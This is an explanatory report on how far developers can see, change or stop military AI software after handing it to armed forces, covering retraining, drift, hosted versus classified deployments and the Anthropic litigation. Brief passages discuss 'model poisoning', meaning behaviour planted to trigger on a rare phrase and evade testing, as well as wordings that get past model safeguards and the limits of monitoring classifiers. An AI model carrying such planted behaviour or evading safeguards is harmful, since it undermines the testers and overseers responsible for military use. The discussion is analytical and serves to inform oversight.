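# Developer control of military AI software after transfer to armed forces

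## What is handed over, and what would control afterwards mean?

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence from companies and laboratories that take no part in the operations where it is used. Some of this software supports decisions by turning imagery, intelligence reports and supply data into assessments and options for staff officers. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, now do part of that work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters in charge of a region or a type of operation) held licences for Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support software. Other software is built into weapons to recognise targets or steer. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022)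 uses the term autonomous weapon system for a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input.

The developer of military AI software is whoever designs or trains it, whether a company, a laboratory or a single programmer. Handover is the point at which the armed force, or a contractor acting for it, takes over running the software. After that, the developer may not know what the software is doing and may be unable to correct it, but may still bear part of the blame for the harm it causes.

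Suppose a company trains a model to identify military supply trucks in drone video. It delivers the model in March, after tests in which the model found nearly all the trucks and mistook few other vehicles for them. By September the fighting has moved into farmland, where farmers are carrying the harvest in trucks covered with tarpaulins, and the model labels these trucks as military. The operator sees one label at a time and may dismiss a few wrong ones without reporting them. A staff officer could find the pattern by comparing a month of labels with later reports from the ground, but only if somebody had kept the labels. Nobody has sent the video to the engineers who trained the model, though they might guess the cause in an afternoon because they know how few covered farm trucks the training images contained.

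The operator can ignore a label, and the commander can switch the tool off. But improving the model takes someone who has the model itself, suitable new images and the skill to retrain it. Even then, the armed force has to test and install the result.

The lorry example is invented, but this kind of failure is familiar. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that did well in ideal conditions but badly when they changed slightly (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). Air Force Times reports that the program was right roughly 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. The experiment is five years old and is no guide to the accuracy of current systems, but it shows that a model's confidence score can't be relied on to reveal its errors, so somebody has to check the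 labels against what was actually on the ground. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can still fail six months into operational use, as its surroundings change or adversaries adapt.

### The chain from programmer to operator

Several organisations are usually involved between the engineers' work and the operator's screen. The programmer chooses training images, or sets the score above which the software draws a box around a vehicle, and often knows the model's weak spots better than anyone else. The company that employs the programmer owns the model and signs the contract. Its customer may be the armed force or an integrator, a firm that combines the model with maps, sensor feeds and other software in a larger system. An integrator that holds the main contract with the armed force is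 also the prime contractor. A cloud provider may run the computers. A military test body decides whether a given version is fit for service, a commander decides whether and how to use it, and an operator works with its output.

Maven Smart System has nearly all of these links. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the data company Palantir is the prime software integrator, and the AI company Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and maps for the US military, took charge of producing the computer-vision models. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved oversight of the whole system to its Chief Digital and AI Office. So a government agency can be the developer of the component that finds vehicles in drone video, while the component that summarises reports comes from a private company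 two contracts away from the user. The NGA also runs an accreditation scheme for computer-vision models, which MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes as the agency's first attempt at criteria for the wider community. The NGA has the expertise to set this standard, but its independence is limited because it also makes such models.

Long chains make it hard to say where a fault lies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the contributing factors included the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and several other failings, one of them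 on the Tornado's side. A developer who corrected only the classification would have removed one of several causes.

The fault may also lie outside the AI. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites press reports that a continuing investigation had found the United States responsible. It also reports that critics of the wider campaign said overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors. But the technical failures described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* concern an ageing military target database whose replacement is years behind schedule. How much the AI contributed has not been publicly established. If the database was the source, a developer monitoring only its own model might have seen nothing wrong.

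Military policy has begun to name these links. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that binds the ministry's staff, from researchers and trials units to end users, and covers both target-recognition software and planning tools. It requires the ministry to keep human responsibility for a system clear throughout the system's life, but leaves each project to work out who holds which duty.

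### What changes hands

"Delivering the software" can mean several different things, and the developer's position afterwards depends on which of them the contract covers.

The most consequential item is the set of model parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An armed force that holds the parameters can run the model on its own computers with no connection to the developer. It does not need outside permission to keep running the model, and the developer receives no signal that the model is in use. With enough skill and data, the armed force can also alter the parameters, and the developer may then have to answer questions about a version of the model it has never seen.

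Source code is the human-readable form of a program. With conventional software, whoever has the code can find and repair a fault. With a trained model, the surrounding code governs things like the camera feed and the display, but the reason the model mistakes a farm lorry for an army truck lies in its parameters. The recipient needs the parameters as well as the code to have a working model, and may still be unable to explain a mistake with both.

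With the training images, an armed force could check whether covered lorries were missing from the start, and with a separate evaluation dataset it could test whether a repaired model is better than the old one. A force that has the parameters without these datasets can run the model indefinitely but depends on the developer for any serious repair. One that also has the datasets needs the developer much less, which gives companies a reason to hold the data back. CSIS points out that the British defence ministry's standard contract conditions developed around patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data, model weights, evaluation datasets or configuration files. The ministry could therefore discover after a failure that it had never secured what it needed for the repair.

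A hosted service involves no transfer of the model. The developer keeps it on computers it controls, and users send in questions or images and get answers back. The developer can therefore keep records, block requests, quickly replace the model or close the account. Military users on a classified network, however, may reach the model through a cloud provider cleared for secret work. The soldier still sees what looks like an online service, but the developer has no more access to the model than if it had shipped the parameters on a disk.

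### Seeing, changing and being permitted

Control after handover has three parts. The developer may be able to see what the system received, what it produced and what followed. It may be able to change the system or stop it. And it may be permitted to do these things by its contract, by secrecy rules and by the government it supplies. A developer can have any one of these without the others. The engineers in the lorry case could retrain the model but could not see that it needed retraining. A company might have a contractual right to usage records stored on a network its staff have no clearance to enter.

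The most detailed public account of one developer's position comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contract restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. An official memorandum claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected the designation, and its findings of fact address the parts of control almost one by one.

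The judge found that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. A limited monitoring tool in the government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot access the scores. Anthropic's role ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model after that. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model themselves, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback. Anthropic did have some say over permitted uses, because its usage policy, the contract terms in which a developer forbids certain uses, applied to the Pentagon's work throughout. But the judge called the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce and no direct way to check.

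These facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a strong reason to show that it had no backdoor. But the government had an equally strong reason to prove that one existed, and it presented no evidence and eventually backed away from the claim. The finding is solid for this company and this arrangement, but it does not carry over to every supplier.

In the ordinary commercial version of Claude, for example, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the US public health agency, the CDC, found that this version refused some of its requests. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the agency and its partners to resolve it. The military deployment involved the same company and model family, but differed in where the model ran and who had access to it.

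Developers can also build limits into a model before transferring it. If they train the model to refuse certain requests, that training remains in the parameters they hand over, whereas a filter that the developer operates works only on the developer's own network. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*, OpenAI's contract of early 2026 allows the Pentagon all lawful uses while OpenAI retains its own safety guardrails. How much control OpenAI keeps depends on whether those guardrails are trained into the model or are filters that OpenAI operates.

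The armed force's own control can also be incomplete. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes far longer. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that he could not easily turn on other models, because the department had relied on one vendor and fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. These accounts can both be true if the quick swap requires a second model that engineers have already integrated and testers have approved. Without one, a commander who distrusts the software can switch it off but has no replacement.

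### The law that applies to an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, regulates attacks through a few basic principles, and software can interfere with each of them.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A commander who knowingly orders a strike on a farm lorry carrying only grain to market breaks this rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who honestly mistook the lorry for an army truck also breaks it. On one view, reported by Bo and colleagues, the rule covers only deliberate attacks on civilians, so a mistake does not breach it. But an attacker who was reckless or indifferent about what the target was may still violate the related ban on indiscriminate attacks.

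Proportionality applies when the target is military but civilians are nearby. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the test is based on what the attacker expected, a terrible result does not by itself prove a violation. Software that undercounts bystanders therefore distorts the proportionality judgment before the attack, by lowering the estimate of civilian harm on which the commander relies.

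Precautions are the practical duties that support the other two principles. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack once it is apparent that the target is not military. A unit that has heard about the mislabelled lorries but keeps trusting the labels without checking them will struggle to show that it met this standard. Lawyers disagree about when the duty begins. If it begins only with the attack, it applies to commanders and operators. Some lawyers think the wider obligation of "constant care" in military operations also covers the programming of the system, in which case the choice of training images could matter legally too.

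A war crime is a serious violation of these rules for which a court can punish an individual. Other breaches, such as failing to take precautions, are unlawful but are not international crimes in their own right. To convict someone of a war crime, the prosecution must also prove what that person intended or knew, which matters greatly in any case against a developer.

A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations and that the law attributes to it. This doesn't require a guilty mind unless the particular rule does. The state must then end the breach, make full reparation and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. One strike can lead both to a claim against the state and to the prosecution of an individual. States disagree about malfunctions. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure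 "is not a violation of IHL as such", while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons even when a malfunction caused them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Swiss one still presupposes an unlawful act. A state is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its behalf or with its authorisation, which may include a private company's engineer who retrains a model for an army.

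## How does military AI software change after handover?

Several people can change how military AI software behaves after handover. An engineer may retrain the model, the developer may send a new version, the integrator may connect a new data feed, and an operator may adjust a setting. Some software can also alter itself. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, treats continuous retraining as part of how the armed forces intend to use machine learning, and concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past".

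Investigators of a bad strike need to know which version of the software was running and who had changed it. They also need a copy of that version, which some kinds of change don't preserve.

### New versions and retraining

A frozen model's parameters stay the same during use, so the software changes only when somebody replaces the model with another. Claude changes this way on the Pentagon's networks. The developer decides when to release a version, and the armed force or its contractor decides when to install it. This can leave a good record, with the old and new parameter files, an installation date and a test report for each version. The Department of Defense also recommends that developers supply a model card describing the model's intended uses and known weaknesses, and a data card describing where the training data came from and how the team processed it.

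A new version may be better on average but worse at something a particular unit relies on. Users also can no longer rely on what they learned about the old version. An analyst who knew that it missed vehicles under trees, for example, has to find out where the new one fails.

Engineers retrain a model away from operations, starting from the version in service and changing its parameters with new data. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes the cycle. The machine logs its successes, its failures and the moments when a person took over. Engineers look for gaps in its performance, collect more examples of whatever caused trouble, and update the model. They release the new version only if it passes testing. Anyone who has kept the old version can compare the two.

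When an armed force retrains the software, the hard part is finding out which of its earlier outputs were correct. A log may record that the software labelled a truck as military and that the operator agreed, but not whether the truck was military. If engineers treat the operator's agreement as proof, they train the next version on any mistakes the operator missed. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard says that getting enough properly labelled and cleaned footage is harder than getting raw footage. He considers label quality far more important than model quality. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, field data may also be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading.

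Engineers rarely build the model from scratch. With transfer learning, they take a model that someone else trained on a large dataset and adapt it using a smaller, related dataset. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that this changes only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the original are likely to remain. If the original is public, an enemy can download it and look for those weaknesses. This risk applies in Ukraine, where engineers rely heavily on open-source vision models to save time and money, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The people who trained the original model may not know where it is used. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*,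 observe that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat.

### Learning in use

A system that learns in use changes its own parameters based on the data it encounters during operations. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) contrasts this with periodic retraining, which human engineers initiate. A person makes only one decision, to switch the learning on, and the later changes depend on what the system encounters.

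The basic update rule is the one engineers use in ordinary training:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error

Each training step updates the model's parameters θ by the rule θ_new = θ_old − η∇E(θ_old). The error E measures how far the model's output was from the right answer. The gradient ∇E gives, for each parameter, how quickly the error would grow if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and the step size η sets how far they move. In ordinary training, engineers repeat this step many times, stop, and test the result. A system that learns in use keeps taking steps after the test. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a strict form of this as online learning, in which the system takes a step after every data point.

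Suppose a toy model has one parameter, the score it gives a vehicle for having a tarpaulin, which starts at 0.5. The correct score is 1 for a military vehicle and 0 for a civilian one, and the error is half the squared difference between the model's score and the correct one. A farm lorry with a tarpaulin scores 0.5, and somebody reports that it is civilian. The gradient is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.05 to 0.45. After ten such reports, it has fallen to about 0.17.

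The model now handles farm lorries better. But the same parameter also scores covered army trucks, so they get 0.17 too, even though the new data included no army trucks. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, which *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), a study of learning systems for military use, defines as the tendency to forget earlier information when learning something new. A real network has millions of parameters and can distinguish many more cases, but different abilities still share parameters. The basic rule counts only the error on the current data, so it does not protect abilities that those data do not exercise.

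The rule also needs a correct answer to learn from, which may not be available in war. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for continued learning after deployment, takes its examples from services with steady feedback, such as ride-sharing platforms that track completed rides. A drone that mislabels a truck may never receive a correction. The drone's designers could let it treat its own confident guesses as correct, but it would then learn from its confident mistakes as if they were correct too.

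Even with good feedback, the results are hard to guarantee in advance. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that many methods for adapting models to changing conditions rely on rules of thumb and seldom have theoretical guarantees of performance.

Learning in use leaves the poorest record, because each update overwrites the previous parameters. Unless the designers built the system to save copies, the model that labelled a truck may no longer exist an hour later. Two drones that left the factory identical may differ after a week of flying over different roads, so a test of one may reveal little about the other.

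Designers can also choose something between full learning and none. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a design for software that defends military networks, describes three options. In the first, the agent does no learning during a mission and relies on databases loaded beforehand. In the second, it runs its learning functions only to gather information about enemy malware, and its own behaviour does not change. In the third, it learns fully in real time, and even its goals and policies change during the mission. Only the third makes the system behave differently from the one that passed the tests, although a supplier could describe either the second or the third as a system that learns on operations.

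### How retraining can make a recogniser worse

Models can also forget earlier training when engineers retrain them offline. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) warns of this when models are periodically retrained on new data, and the same risk applies to target recognition.

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle recogniser passes its acceptance test while mistaking 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. The army sends it to a front that nearly all civilians have fled, and engineers retrain it on images from there. Almost every vehicle in those images is military, so a model biased towards the label "military" is nearly always right. The retraining raises its error rate on civilian vehicles to 4 per cent. The army then uses the new version around a town where 500 civilian vehicles pass each day, and it mislabels 20 of them a day, compared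 with 5 for the old version.

The engineers could easily miss an increase in civilian vehicles labelled as military. Suppose they test the old and new versions on 10,000 images from the same front, of which 9,600 show military vehicles and 400 show civilian ones. The old version recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and the new one 97 per cent. The overall share of correct answers rises from about 90 to about 97 per cent, which looks like a success, but the number of civilian vehicles labelled as military rises from 4 to 16. The engineers would have to count those errors separately to notice the increase, and they would need many more images of civilian traffic than are available from this front to measure it well.

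Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the same danger in actual weapons. When engineers repeatedly tune a system for one narrow setting, its performance can suffer in environments that its original training covered but where nobody has field-tested it. *Physical AI* recommends judging each update by how well the system performs new tasks and how well it retains its old skills. A force that has kept the original acceptance test can rerun it, which in the invented case would immediately reveal the jump from 1 to 4 per cent.

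### Updates pooled from many devices

An armed force with hundreds of sensors can use recordings from all of them to improve a single model. Usually the devices send their recordings to a centre, where engineers train the model and send the updated version back to every device. Ukraine's Zvook network, which uses microphones to detect low-flying drones and missiles over about 20,000 square kilometres, works roughly like this. CSIS reports that the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train the model on its sound. The team then upgrades all the stations remotely. It decides when to update and can keep the recordings and both the old and new versions of the model.

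Federated learning, another way of pooling, keeps the recordings on the devices. Each device trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the changed parameters. A central computer averages them and sends the average to the devices. This saves bandwidth and avoids sending sensitive footage over the network, but nobody at the centre has the images that caused a change.

Averaging also means that data collected by one device changes the model on all the others. Suppose ten drones each start with the toy model's tarpaulin score of 0.5. Two fly over farmland, where their scores fall to 0.17, and the other eight record nothing relevant. The average is about 0.43, and all ten drones now give covered army trucks a lower score. An investigator who examined only the history of one of the eight would find no reason for the change. The centre would have to keep every device's contribution to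 every round to trace it.

### Changes around a frozen model

A system can behave differently without any change to its parameters. Most language-model systems, for instance, attach standing instructions to each question a user types. If an administrator changes "list possible launch sites" to "list confirmed launch sites", the staff officer gets a shorter list and may not know why.

Stored information and connected tools can also change the software's output. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, currently adapt mainly through the material supplied with each request, according to *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes updating their parameters as well. This material can include notes from earlier sessions or new intelligence reports. Similarly, if the integrator links the model to a different target database, the same question can produce a different recommendation.

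The simplest change is to adjust a threshold. Suppose a recogniser marks a vehicle as military when its score exceeds 0.9, and an operator worried about missing targets lowers this to 0.7. The software will then mark more real military vehicles, but probably also more farm lorries. The change takes a second, and others can reconstruct it later only if the software logs its settings.

Armed forces can deliberately change how the software behaves after handover, with a clear line of authority. On US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system, which tracks and engages air and missile threats, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission before each deployment. The board then prepares packages of settings for semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate, as Feldman and colleagues describe. The crew can therefore decide how the system will behave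 without involving the developer.

Comparing parameter files does not reveal changes to the instructions, stored notes, database or threshold. An investigator could confirm that the model on the computer is exactly the one the developer delivered and still not know why it gave a particular answer, because the explanation may lie in any of these as they stood at that moment. Feldman and colleagues argue that military systems should record their inputs so that people can trace them to actions or recommendations.

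Memory can also make a frozen model behave like one that learns in use. Singh and Loianno (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, describe a robotic system whose core parameters stay frozen after it leaves the laboratory while a separate memory grows in the field. When the system completes a slightly unfamiliar task and verifies the result, it stores what worked as a new entry, without using the gradient rule. In their tests, this raised the success rate of its actions by 13.9 percentage points. The system falls outside the strict definition of learning in use because its core is frozen, but its behavior still changes in the field, and no engineer approves each new entry. Separate entries should be easier to inspect and delete than a change spread across millions of parameters.

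### Why a frozen model can still drift

Drift, a change in performance over time, comes either from a change in the model, as in the retraining example, or from a change in the conditions in which it is used. A frozen model can still drift when conditions change, because its parameters reflect the conditions in its training data.

The enemy has good reason to change the images that the software receives. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, which can cause recognition software as well as people to misidentify objects. Terrain and season also change the images, as harvest time did with the covered lorries. A new camera, or the same camera at a greater height, can make a familiar vehicle look unfamiliar. The correct label can also change even when the image does not. If an army starts moving its troops in ordinary delivery vans, a model that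 has correctly labelled such vans as civilian for a year will mislabel some of them.

Ukraine's Avengers team, which builds recognition software for the defence ministry, faced several of these changes at once. In 2022 it trained models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, where Russian columns were passing. According to CSIS, when the Russians withdrew from the north, that traffic ended in most areas and the models became less useful. The team turned to drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at varying angles, sizes and resolutions. It had to build new datasets and eventually settled on many small models, each for a particular kind of footage.

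A model's output can become less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same. Before retraining, the invented recogniser wrongly labels 5 of the 500 civilian vehicles that pass each day as "military". If it also correctly labels 95 military vehicles, 5 per cent of its "military" labels are wrong. Then the army it is watching withdraws, leaving only 5 military vehicles a day for it to find. The recogniser still makes 5 mistakes, but now half of its "military" labels are wrong. An operator who learned to trust it in the first week sees no sign of this change on the screen.

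This kind of drift occurs without anyone on the user's side changing the software, so the version number and parameter file stay the same. People can detect it only by comparing the model's output with what was on the ground. The Department of Defense warns that drift can be gradual or sudden, and that small changes in input can produce sharply different output. A model may therefore work through several weeks of worsening conditions and then fail abruptly.

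### What fielded systems do

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 points much more strongly to military AI software being retrained between missions than to it learning during use. Some of the best-known automatic weapons don't use machine learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes that air-defence systems can count as autonomous weapons but generally run on simple, rule-based software. Learning after deployment is also uncommon in civilian software. *Position* reports that programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) typically stop learning once deployed.

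Ukraine is the best-documented military case. CSIS's account from early 2025, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes companies that put small recognition models on cheap chips and frequently retrain them on new operational data to keep up with decoys and camouflage. CSIS also writes in general terms about AI that refines its responses after each operation, but it adds that battlefield AI was still limited to basic recognition and tracking. In the specific cases it describes, people collect the data and update the models.

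The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a similar situation in June 2025. Drones performed tasks their makers had trained them for, and people had to modify and retrain the models for new or complex surroundings. A drone with machine vision could store the image of a target and follow it as it moved, but storing an image for one attack does not change the model that future attacks will use. Neither Ukraine nor Russia was then using AI drones at scale.

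That last finding is now dated. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that by May 2026 Ukraine was rapidly expanding its use of drones with AI-assisted target recognition. The newer evidence, however, still describes training as centralised. In March 2026 Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine was opening a constantly updated collection of combat footage, with millions of annotated frames, to companies from allied countries. A defence ministry official told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, and can't copy or extract the data.

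Retraining centrally has practical advantages. Anything an attack drone has learned is lost when it explodes on its target. Training generally needs more computing power than running a finished model, and these drones carry small, inexpensive chips. Developers also told Euromaidan Press that tasks such as tracking at night and spotting a distant drone each need their own training and evaluation, which is easier to organise in one place.

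Manufacturers can describe retraining in ways that make it sound like continuous learning. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) claims that Aegis "learns from every mission" and continually adapts. In the process it describes, mission data go from the ship to the company's AI centre, where specialists process them to update the files that hold the model's weights. The company says this now takes days or even hours, whereas a full software update took weeks or months. It is working with the Navy on plans to move the processing on board, which could bring learning close to real time. The developer currently takes part in every update, but would not necessarily have to if the ship did the processing itself.

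For other systems, the makers haven't published enough to show whether the software changes itself after handover. An announcement on Soldier Systems Daily, a trade site, says that a partnership to improve sensors from the Swedish company Saab produces a system that "continuously learns from operational data". That could mean that the sensor changes its own parameters or that a central platform sends it regular updates. Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses a planning platform called PRISMA that analyses data from earlier drone missions, according to The Insider. A model with fixed parameters could also do this by taking the mission data as input, as it would a map.

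Reports about Russia also leave unclear whether the software changes after handover. The Institute for the Study of War relays a Ukrainian expert's account of Russian swarm drones that reportedly choose their targets and strike without operator approval. The drones could do all of this with fixed parameters. The institute also judged in 2025 that Russia still needed a cloud system to store front-line data and train its drones systematically.

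None of these accounts documents a fielded weapon that changes its own parameters during operations. Secret programmes may exist, and outsiders can't inspect a weapon's parameters before and after a mission, so the accounts show at most that learning in use is probably rare. Figures on how retraining affects errors are also scarce. CSIS's profile of ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit for strike drones, lists tanks and civilian cars among the things the software can identify. It reports that the kit locks on from a kilometre away with a precision of roughly 90 centimetres, but doesn't give a figure for how often the software confuses a civilian car with a military vehicle.

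## What can developers still see and correct?

In the documented cases, people change military AI software by collecting data, retraining the model and installing the result. Whether the developer takes part depends largely on where the software runs. It may run on a classified or disconnected military network, on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, or on a weapon that connects to a network only occasionally.

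The table shows what developers can usually see and correct under each arrangement. A contract can change some of these entries, and a large system may combine two or three arrangements. Logs are stored records of a system's inputs and outputs.

| Where the software runs | Who holds the logs | Who can install a new version | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified or disconnected network | The armed force and its contractors | The armed force, after testing | The armed force |
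| Hosted service | The developer or cloud company, whose staff may have promised not to read them | The company that runs the service | The company or the armed force |
| Weapon that rarely connects | The weapon, until its unit downloads them | The unit or a visiting technician | The commander before launch; afterwards, only someone with a working link |

### A model on a network its developer cannot enter

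The lawsuit over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk has made the Pentagon's use of Claude the best-documented case of the first arrangement. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's staff still can't see the Pentagon's prompts.

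Anthropic can't read the risk scores that Claude Gov records, and the tool that produces them can't block a request or affect the model's answer. If a unit started using Claude for something the company forbids, the scores might rise, but someone on the government's side would have to notice and tell Anthropic. An ordinary mistake, such as a summary that leaves out a village, might not affect the scores, because a harmless prompt can still get a wrong answer.

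Developers sometimes hear about military uses in other ways. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in a particular operation, in a comment to another software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The executive can't have learned of the operation by reading the prompts. A developer that depends on conversations like this will miss some uses and can't know how many.

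Correcting the model is also slow, because Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one. It can't patch a few lines as it could in a conventional program.

Suppose Claude keeps confusing two villages with similar names when it summarises intelligence reports. An analyst notices and tells the department's technical staff, who report the fault to Anthropic. The staff may have to leave out the original prompt because it is secret, in which case Anthropic's engineers must try to reproduce the confusion with invented reports. After the engineers train a new model, the cloud provider and the department test it, and the department decides whether and when to install it. This division of work follows the judge's findings.

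The testers give the model prompts that imitate its real uses, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with people's responses to the same prompts. They have to test more than the two villages, because the new model may do worse on questions that the old one answered well.

The judge also accepted that a deployed Claude model can't "degrade or change on [its] own". That is true of its parameters, but drift can still make its answers less reliable, and under this arrangement Anthropic would be among the last to find out.

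During the case, the government changed its account of what it feared. On 17 March 2026, Michael said in a declaration that it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of Claude. In later filings, the government called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that a supplier plants harmful behaviour in a model before delivering it.

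The judge answered that the department tests each new model and controls when it goes into service. The government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault, and did not claim that its audit of the installed Anthropic software had found one. That lack of evidence doesn't establish that the tests would catch every fault. Testers can try only a sample of possible prompts, so they could miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

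The two sides no longer disagree on the narrower question of access after deployment. In a parallel case before a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic denied having any kind of "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*). In that case too, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had control after deployment, according to a law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The analysis adds that the court still upheld a separate designation, partly because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

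Testing and approval protect the department from harmful updates but also delay good ones. If Anthropic discovered a serious fault and had a better model ready, the faulty one would stay in service until the department had tested and approved its replacement. The department could skip some tests in an emergency, but it would have less protection against the poisoning it fears.

Only the department and its contractors can stop Claude on these networks. An office can stop sending prompts immediately, but removing Claude from everything built around it takes longer. The department allowed 180 days when it ordered Claude's removal in March 2026. Anthropic claimed in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on the department's classified systems. An office that stopped using Claude immediately might therefore have had no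 comparable model to use.

In response to questions about the Israeli military's use of its products, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices. It said this is typical of software that customers run themselves.

### When the supplier runs the service

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement with the same department. The company says that its models will run only in the cloud and that it will operate the safeguards around them. It won't supply models without safety training or put models on edge devices (machines such as drones that run software on board). Engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

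These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect requests or answers. Because a classifier is separate from the model, OpenAI can change it without training a new model. If users found a wording that got the model to give forbidden help, the company might be able to block that wording while it worked on a lasting fix. Anthropic cannot make this kind of quick fix on the Pentagon's networks.

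OpenAI also claims that running and updating the classifiers will let it verify independently that the department doesn't cross its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. This claim is much stronger than any Anthropic could make about Claude Gov. OpenAI contrasts its approach with that of other laboratories, which it says have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

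The claim warrants caution. OpenAI published the statement the day after it reached the agreement, so it describes a plan, not results from running the service. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the two sides were understood not to have signed a formal contract yet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. OpenAI's statement also leaves open whether its cleared staff can read individual prompts, how many such staff there will be, and what happens when a classifier flags something during an operation.

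The harshest criticism came from the head of a rival company that had just lost its Pentagon business. The California judge's order cites an article that purports to reproduce an internal memorandum in which Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about it was lies. The passages the judge quotes don't explain why the safeguards would fail, so they are a reason to want evidence from OpenAI but don't show that the safeguards don't work.

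A classifier may be unable to tell how the model's answers will be used. An officer might ask the model to summarise five reports about a compound and list the vehicles seen there. The request would be the same whether the officer was planning an aid delivery or an air strike. The decision to strike would be made later, in another program or at a meeting, where the classifier has nothing to examine. OpenAI could catch a user who openly asks for something forbidden, but would find it much harder to trace what an ordinary answer led to.

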